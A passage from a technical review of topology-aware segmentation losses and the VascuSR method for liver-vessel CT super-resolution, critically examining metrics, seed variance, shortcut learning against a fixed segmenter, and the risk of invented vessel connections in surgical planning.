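With clDice, the network detected every bundle and produced almost no false regions, yet its mask barely overlapped the labels. One huge region covering the whole slice would produce this pattern, since it would touch every bundle and count as correct. Dice, a pixel score, revealed the failure. The result is weak evidence of how clDice performs on blood vessels, because these labels outline areas containing many fibres rather than single thin lines.

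Romero Avila and colleagues also combined the masks from Betti matching and Topograph, keeping every pixel marked in either one. This raised the detection rate for sparse bundles from 82% to 93%. But the combined mask covered more than three times the labelled area, and 47% of its pixels lay more than 32 pixels from any true bundle, compared with 11% for Topograph alone. The researchers propose this share of distant pixels as an additional score.

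Their analysis also exposed an averaging problem. By convention, a slice with no bundles of a given type gets a perfect detection rate for that type. In one brain, 8 of 33 slices had no medium-density bundles. The detection rate for these bundles was 91% when averaged over slices, but 80% when calculated over all such bundles in that brain.

### How far to trust the published gains

Several evaluators compared methods they had helped develop. Valverde had co-developed the region-wise loss, but it did worse than the ordinary loss in most of the brick-wall tests, so there is no sign of favouritism. The 2026 study that reversed the FIVES result promotes its own new method, which performed best on most of its 13 datasets.

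Berger and Lux had both worked on Topograph, and their co-author Paetzold had helped develop clDice and Betti matching. This overlap matters little for the warning about connectivity, which anyone can check by counting components under both rules, but more for rankings, because the evaluator chooses every method's settings.

Results from ten random seeds show which differences are too large to be explained by chance. On DRIVE, the component errors of the ordinary loss and clDice differed by 111, with standard deviations between runs of 16 and 9, so comparing a single run of each would almost certainly have given the same ranking.

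On CREMI with augmentation, the warping loss had a 60% higher average loop error than the ordinary loss did, but both had standard deviations of about 1,000. If the results follow a normal distribution, a researcher who trained each network once would get a lower loop error with the warping loss about one time in six. Valverde and colleagues could make almost any of the losses look best on CREMI by choosing the random seed.

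Valverde and colleagues argue that results on brick walls carry over to other images, and report correlations of 0.64 to 0.93 between the losses' errors on the walls and their errors on four older datasets. The highest correlation, for CREMI, depends almost entirely on the region-separation loss, which failed badly on both CREMI and the walls. Without that loss, the correlation calculated from the published averages drops from 0.93 to 0.34. The brick-wall results are therefore more useful for identifying a loss that fails than for predicting how the others rank.

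The claim that a topological loss can reduce breaks without lowering Dice is well supported, since it held on DRIVE and on the brick walls over ten seeds. The exact size of a published gain is much less reliable, because more data, longer training or simple augmentation can shrink or even reverse it. Small differences between two topological losses, measured in one run on a few images, are almost useless for predicting which will work better on new data. Developers need to compare the losses on their own images, using several seeds, a well-trained ordinary loss as the baseline and a score that accounts for where the connections are.

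## Liver vessels in CT: super-resolution with vessel guidance

Before removing part of a liver, a surgeon has to know where two trees of blood vessels run. The portal vein brings blood from the intestines and divides into ever smaller branches, while the hepatic veins collect the blood and carry it towards the heart. Surgeons plan operations from CT scans, so a reconstruction error that breaks or joins these vessels can change the plan. The VascuSR method uses a model of both trees to guide the learned reconstruction of coarse CT images. A segmentation network then finds the vessels in the reconstructed images, so a break in a vessel can come from either the reconstruction or the segmentation.

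### Two trees and one cut

Each portal branch feeds its own part of the liver. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence‐Based Liver‐Related Semantic Segmentation Techniques and Applications* describes software that lets surgeons choose which branches to cut, then outlines the tissue those branches feed and simulates the remaining liver. Such plans can be accurate. In one hand-drawn example from *How Much Is Enough?*, where tumours touched all three main hepatic veins, the predicted remnant was 994 mL and the real one was 1,006 mL.

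*Fully automated assessment of the future liver remnant in a blood-free setting* puts the minimum size of the remnant at 20 to 40% of the liver. Suppose a patient has a liver of 1,500 mL and needs to keep 25%. A program assigns each piece of tissue to the nearest portal branch connected to the tree, and calculates that 450 mL (30%) will remain after the operation. But 150 mL of this tissue depends on a branch that the surgeon will cut. The mask has a gap at the start of that branch, so the program ignores it and assigns its tissue to a neighbouring branch. Only 300 mL (20%) will keep its blood supply.

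A false connection can cause the opposite error. If the mask joins a healthy branch to the trunk that the surgeon will cut, the program counts the branch's tissue as lost, and the surgeon may reject a safe operation.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hepatic Vessel Map (HVM)* that mixing up the two trees can also lead surgeons to misidentify the plane to cut along. In lung surgery, *A fully automated noncontrast CT 3‐D reconstruction algorithm enabled accurate anatomical demonstration* reports missed and mislabelled vessels in both automatic and manual models. Two assessors judged that three of these errors could lead a surgeon to tie off the wrong vessel or cause bleeding.

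Surgeons can spot a segmentation mistake by comparing the vessel model with the scan, but not if the reconstruction network has already removed a vessel from the scan or joined it to another.

### Earlier reconstructions with missing branches

Researchers had already seen such errors in MR angiography, which makes flowing blood appear bright. Radiologists often view these scans as projections, in which each pixel shows the brightest point along a line through the head. If a reconstruction makes a thin vessel slightly darker than the tissue in front of or behind it, the vessel vanishes from the projection.

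In *Two-Stage Deep Learning for Accelerated 3D Time-of-Flight MRA*, Chung, Cha and colleagues (2020) reconstructed brain angiograms at fourfold and eightfold acceleration. A neuroradiologist who examined example images found that a conventionally trained network lost very fine branches at fourfold acceleration and made even large vessels irregular and discontinuous at eightfold. The team's own method preserved the large vessels at eightfold acceleration but still lost fine branches. One of its images also showed a mild narrowing that was absent from the complete scan. The neuroradiologist thought a reader could easily dismiss it after checking the original slices.

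Small vessels can also disappear in reconstruction without a neural network. De Buck, Jezzard and Hess (2021), in *Optimization of Undersampling Parameters for 3D Intracranial Compressed Sensing MR Angiography*, used compressed sensing on scans of six volunteers. They estimated how many vessels were visible by counting brightness peaks along lines across each image. Compared with complete scans, scans accelerated 7.2-fold had 3% fewer peaks across the brain, but 17% fewer in a group of small deep arteries involved in many strokes. At 15-fold acceleration, the losses were 18% and 45%. These figures are for the better of two ways of choosing which frequencies to measure. The other lost 60% of the peaks in the small arteries at 15-fold acceleration, so part of the loss came from the choice of measurements.

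A sharper angiogram can also be less accurate. In *Variational Autoencoders with a Structural Similarity Loss in Time of Flight MRAs*, Timmins, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2021) trained networks to compress and rebuild angiograms. Training with SSIM gave better-looking images than training with squared error, but the vessels segmented from them had a lower Dice (0.73 compared with 0.84 on one dataset). PSNR also favoured squared error, so in this case it was a better guide to vessel accuracy than visual appearance was.

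*Topology-Preserving Computed Tomography Super-Resolution Based on Dual-Stream Diffusion Model* (Chu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) adds vessel information to CT super-resolution, using a diffusion model that processes the image and its structures in two streams. A filter emphasises tube-shaped and blob-shaped structures, and training compares the output with the original scan before and after this filtering. This favours vessels without requiring vessel labels, but the filter measures local shape and does not identify which tree a branch belongs to.

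They report that vessel segmentation was at least as good on their reconstructed scans as on the original high-resolution scans. A reconstruction cannot contain more information about the patient than the original, so a better score probably means the vessels were easier for the segmentation program to find.

### The feedback loop in VascuSR

In *VascuSR*, Ni, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced each CT slice from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, kept the number of slices the same, and had networks restore the original resolution. Each coarse pixel replaces 64 fine ones. If a fine pixel is 0.75 mm wide, a coarse one is 6 mm wide, which is wider than many of the vessel branches inside the liver.

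VascuSR restores a scan in a loop:

1. **Reconstruct.** A diffusion model called ResShift sharpens the coarse scan slice by slice, at first without any vessel information.
2. **Extract the vessels.** A segmentation network called VSNet estimates the probability that each voxel belongs to a hepatic vein, a portal vein or the background.
3. **Refine them in 3D.** A second generative network corrects the vessel map, using what it learned from hand-labelled vessel trees.
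4. **Feed them back.** A small network called a controller passes the corrected map to ResShift, which reconstructs the same coarse scan again.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat with the new images. Ni and colleagues used three rounds for one dataset and two for the other. Three rounds take about six minutes per scan, most of it spent on the refinement.

The refiner works on a scale from −1 (background) to +1 (vessel). Suppose VSNet gives a voxel in a faint branch a vessel probability of 0.3, which corresponds to −0.4, and random noise raises the value to −0.2. If the voxel is labelled as vessel, the refiner is trained to move it from −0.2 to +1. In use, it makes this move in ten steps of 0.12 if it predicts the target correctly. Any voxel that ends above 0 counts as vessel. The refiner can therefore restore a branch that an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would delete, if it can infer the branch from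 the surrounding vessels.

The refiner runs eight times with different noise, which can produce eight different vessel maps. The corrected map includes a voxel if at least three of the eight maps contain it, or at least four for the second dataset. Ni and colleagues chose these thresholds using separate validation scans.

### Pixel scores and broken vessels

The main comparison used 30 test scans from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon (MSD), a public collection whose original labels do not separate the hepatic veins from the portal veins. Ni and colleagues used newer labels that do, and applied the same fixed VSNet to every method's output. Each pair of values in the table gives the result for the hepatic veins first, then the portal veins. clDice is the centerline score introduced for retinal vessels.

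| Images given to VSNet | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | clDice | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation, without a network | 25.31 | 0.774 | 0.248 / 0.196 | 27.6 / 13.0 |
| SwinIR, trained to minimise pixel error | 34.44 | 0.916 | 0.586 / 0.463 | 31.6 / 28.1 |
| ResShift | 32.83 | 0.890 | 0.588 / 0.446 | 31.0 / 26.0 |
| ResShift with Dice and clDice losses | 32.62 | 0.882 | 0.639 / 0.473 | 39.6 / 30.4 |
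| VascuSR | 32.77 | 0.888 | 0.645 / 0.529 | 22.7 / 22.4 |
| Original high-resolution scan | – | – | 0.762 / 0.735 | Not reported |

In the hand-drawn labels, each vessel tree is one connected piece. SwinIR had the best PSNR and SSIM, but its hepatic veins were broken into 31.6 pieces on average. VascuSR's averaged 22.7 pieces, although its PSNR was 1.67 dB lower, which corresponds to a mean squared error nearly 50% higher.

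A comparison within VascuSR isolates the effect of the vessel map. With an empty map, the network had a PSNR of 32.78 dB and a clDice of 0.429 for portal veins. After three rounds of feedback, clDice rose to 0.529, while PSNR was almost unchanged at 32.77 dB. A developer who tracked only PSNR would have missed the improvement.

The remaining 22.7 pieces are not all severed branches. The largest piece contained 94% of the hepatic vein volume with VascuSR and 91% with ResShift, so most of the others must be small. Ni and colleagues show some examples where VascuSR reconnected vessels and others where small isolated pieces disappeared. The component count does not distinguish reconnected vessels from pieces that disappeared.

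On the second dataset, HVM, which has 29 test scans, VascuSR produced fewer components than ResShift, with 31.8 instead of 48.7 for hepatic veins and 45.0 instead of 66.7 for portal veins. PSNR was slightly lower, at 23.40 dB instead of 23.50 dB. The labels average more than seven components per tree. Ni and colleagues found isolated fragments in them, and gaps where the hepatic veins enter the inferior vena cava, so even a perfect reconstruction would have more than one component under these labels.

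In a smaller test on heart arteries, VascuSR raised clDice from 0.838 to 0.853, close to the 0.861 for the original scans. Ni and colleagues did not report component counts for this test.

### Why the blurriest images have the fewest pieces

Bicubic interpolation left only 13.0 portal vein components, far fewer than VascuSR did, because it lost most of the tree. Suppose a portal tree has a trunk and 30 branches. One reconstruction shows all of them, but 25 branches have a gap where they leave the trunk, so it has 26 components. A blurred reconstruction that shows only the trunk and 12 isolated patches has 13.

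The interpolated images were much worse on the other scores. Their Dice for portal veins was 0.23, compared with 0.64 for VascuSR. The average distance between predicted and true centerlines was 18.2 mm, compared with 6.6 mm. On HVM, interpolation even had the fewest components for both trees, with 28.9 for hepatic veins and 23.3 for portal veins.

### Training the image network on vessel scores

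Ni and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, adding the vessel scores to ResShift's training loss:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{image}}+\lambda\,\bigl(L_{\mathrm{Dice}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{clDice}}\bigr)$$

ResShift produces an image, VSNet segments it, and the last two terms compare the segmentation with the labelled vessels. Training updates ResShift but not VSNet. On the MSD scans, this training raised clDice for both trees, but the number of components also rose, from 31.0 to 39.6 for hepatic veins and from 26.0 to 30.4 for portal veins. On HVM, the number of components rose for hepatic veins and fell for portal veins.

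Ni and colleagues suggest that the loss used in training does not enforce every connection in the finished mask. Suppose a centerline is 100 voxels long, and VSNet gives four consecutive voxels a probability of 0.45 and the other 96 a probability of 1. During training, the part of clDice that measures coverage of the true centerline is then 0.978, so closing the gap could raise it by only 0.022. Thresholding at 0.5 leaves the vessel in two pieces.

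Alternatively, the network may have recovered additional branches in fragments, which would raise both clDice and the component count. The largest piece's share of the vessel volume fell for both trees, which fits either explanation.

They also suspect that ResShift learned a shortcut, making vessels easier for VSNet to detect without reconstructing them more accurately. Three results support this:

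- **Brightness.** Within 3 mm of the vessels, the new images were too bright by 12.6 Hounsfield units, the standard scale for CT brightness. ResShift's original error was 2.0 units, and VascuSR's was 4.1.
- **A second segmentation program.** With TotalSegmentator, which played no part in the training, Dice fell from 0.291 to 0.280. VascuSR raised it to 0.318.
- **An example image.** VSNet's outline ran continuously across a gap in a portal vein, although the vessel in the CT image still looked interrupted.

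PSNR fell by only 0.2 dB over the whole image but by 1.6 dB near the vessels, so measuring pixel error there revealed the damage. PSNR near the vessels still did not measure whether they stayed connected, since ResShift scored slightly higher on it than VascuSR but had more broken vessels.

VascuSR trains its image network to match the original scan and trains its refiner separately on the vessel labels. The image network's loss has no vessel score, which removes the direct incentive to exploit VSNet. This also saves computing time, because training does not pass corrections back through a 3D segmentation network. On HVM, training the refiner took about 25 GPU-hours, compared with 95 for training ResShift with the vessel losses.

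A topological loss can also work without a segmentation network. *Topology-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Semantic Communication* (2026) applies persistent homology directly to the reconstructed image, for networks that compress and transmit images. The loss penalises differences between the bright components and loops of the original and those of the reconstruction. The reconstruction network therefore cannot lower the loss by exploiting a segmentation network's errors, but the loss counts every bright structure. In a liver CT scan, these would include bones. The loss also would not directly distinguish hepatic veins from portal veins, because the two can have similar brightness.

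### One segmentation network for every image

Every component count in the study depends on VSNet, which makes errors even on the original scans. Its clDice on those scans was 0.762 for hepatic veins and 0.735 for portal veins, and super-resolution cannot have caused the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. VascuSR closed about a third of the gap between ResShift and these values.

The component count for VSNet on the original scans is missing. If VSNet splits the hepatic veins into 20 pieces on those scans, VascuSR's 22.7 is almost as good as this test allows. If it finds only 3, the reconstruction causes most of the breaks. Running VSNet on the original scans and counting the components would show how much of the fragmentation comes from the reconstruction.

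The comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute counts, because every method was tested with the same VSNet. But VascuSR also uses VSNet inside its loop, and its refiner was trained on VSNet's output, so its images may suit VSNet particularly well. The result with TotalSegmentator is evidence against this being the whole explanation. However, that test measured only Dice on the MSD scans, and no test with a second program has confirmed that VascuSR's vessels are less broken. Ni and colleagues attribute the low Dice values partly to large veins outside the liver that the labels include and TotalSegmentator omits.

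### Connections that the scan does not support

The refiner adds vessels that are likely to exist, so it can add some that don't. It receives VSNet's probabilities but neither the coarse scan nor the reconstructed image. If VSNet finds two stubs facing each other, the refiner may join them because such stubs usually belong to one vessel in the training labels. The controller then passes the joined vessel to ResShift, which may draw it into the CT image.

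A coarse scan may not distinguish a blocked vessel from a narrowed one. Suppose a coarse pixel is 6 mm wide and stores the average brightness of the area it covers. A vessel 3 mm wide that crosses the pixel with a 2 mm gap covers 3 × 4 = 12 square millimetres of it. An unbroken vessel 2 mm wide covers 2 × 6 = 12 square millimetres and gives the same average. The neighbouring pixels may suggest which is more likely, but they could also look the same in both cases.

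The voting rule also favours adding vessels. If the eight runs reflected the true probabilities, a voxel marked as vessel in exactly three of them would be background five times out of eight. Including it may still improve Dice, since missing a thin vessel lowers the score, but a surgeon may prefer a different balance between missing and invented branches.

Ni and colleagues justify the loop with an inequality:

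$$\text{final vessel error}\le\text{refinement error}+\text{transfer error}$$

The refinement error is the difference between the corrected map and the true vessels. The transfer error is the difference between that map and the vessels found in the next reconstruction. If the refiner adds a false link and ResShift reproduces it exactly, the transfer error is 0 but the link remains.

The tests give some protection against widespread invention of vessels, because Dice, clDice and the centerline distance all get worse when a network adds many vessels that are not in the labels. All three improved with VascuSR. An empty vessel map gave no consistent improvement over ResShift, so the gain depends on the vessel information and not just on a larger network.

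But the study did not count false connections, which can improve a component count. If VascuSR joined two branches that should be separate, the number of components would fall or stay the same. A count of loops or a Betti matching error would reveal some of these errors. Tracing each branch back to the trunk and comparing its route with the labels could reveal the rest. Ni and colleagues also do not report checking whether the finished image matches the coarse scan when reduced again to 64 by 64 pixels.

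The results may not carry over to real coarse scans either. In *VoDaSuRe*, Høeg, Bardenfleth and colleagues (2026) found that much of the reported performance of 3D super-resolution comes from training on artificially reduced images instead of real low-resolution scans. VascuSR's inputs were also artificially reduced, and hospital CT slices usually have 512 by 512 pixels already. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves the depiction of peripancreatic arteries* reports that its method showed small arteries in patients more sharply than two other reconstruction methods did, but sharpness does not establish that each artery connects to the right branch.

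Scans of patients with blocked vessels would be a harder test. Xie and colleagues note that tumours and blockages of the portal vein can change the shape and connections of liver vessels, and about 60% of the patients in HVM have a fatty or cirrhotic liver. Researchers could select scans with a confirmed blockage, reduce them to 64 by 64 pixels, and count how often VascuSR draws an open vessel where the original scan shows a closed one.
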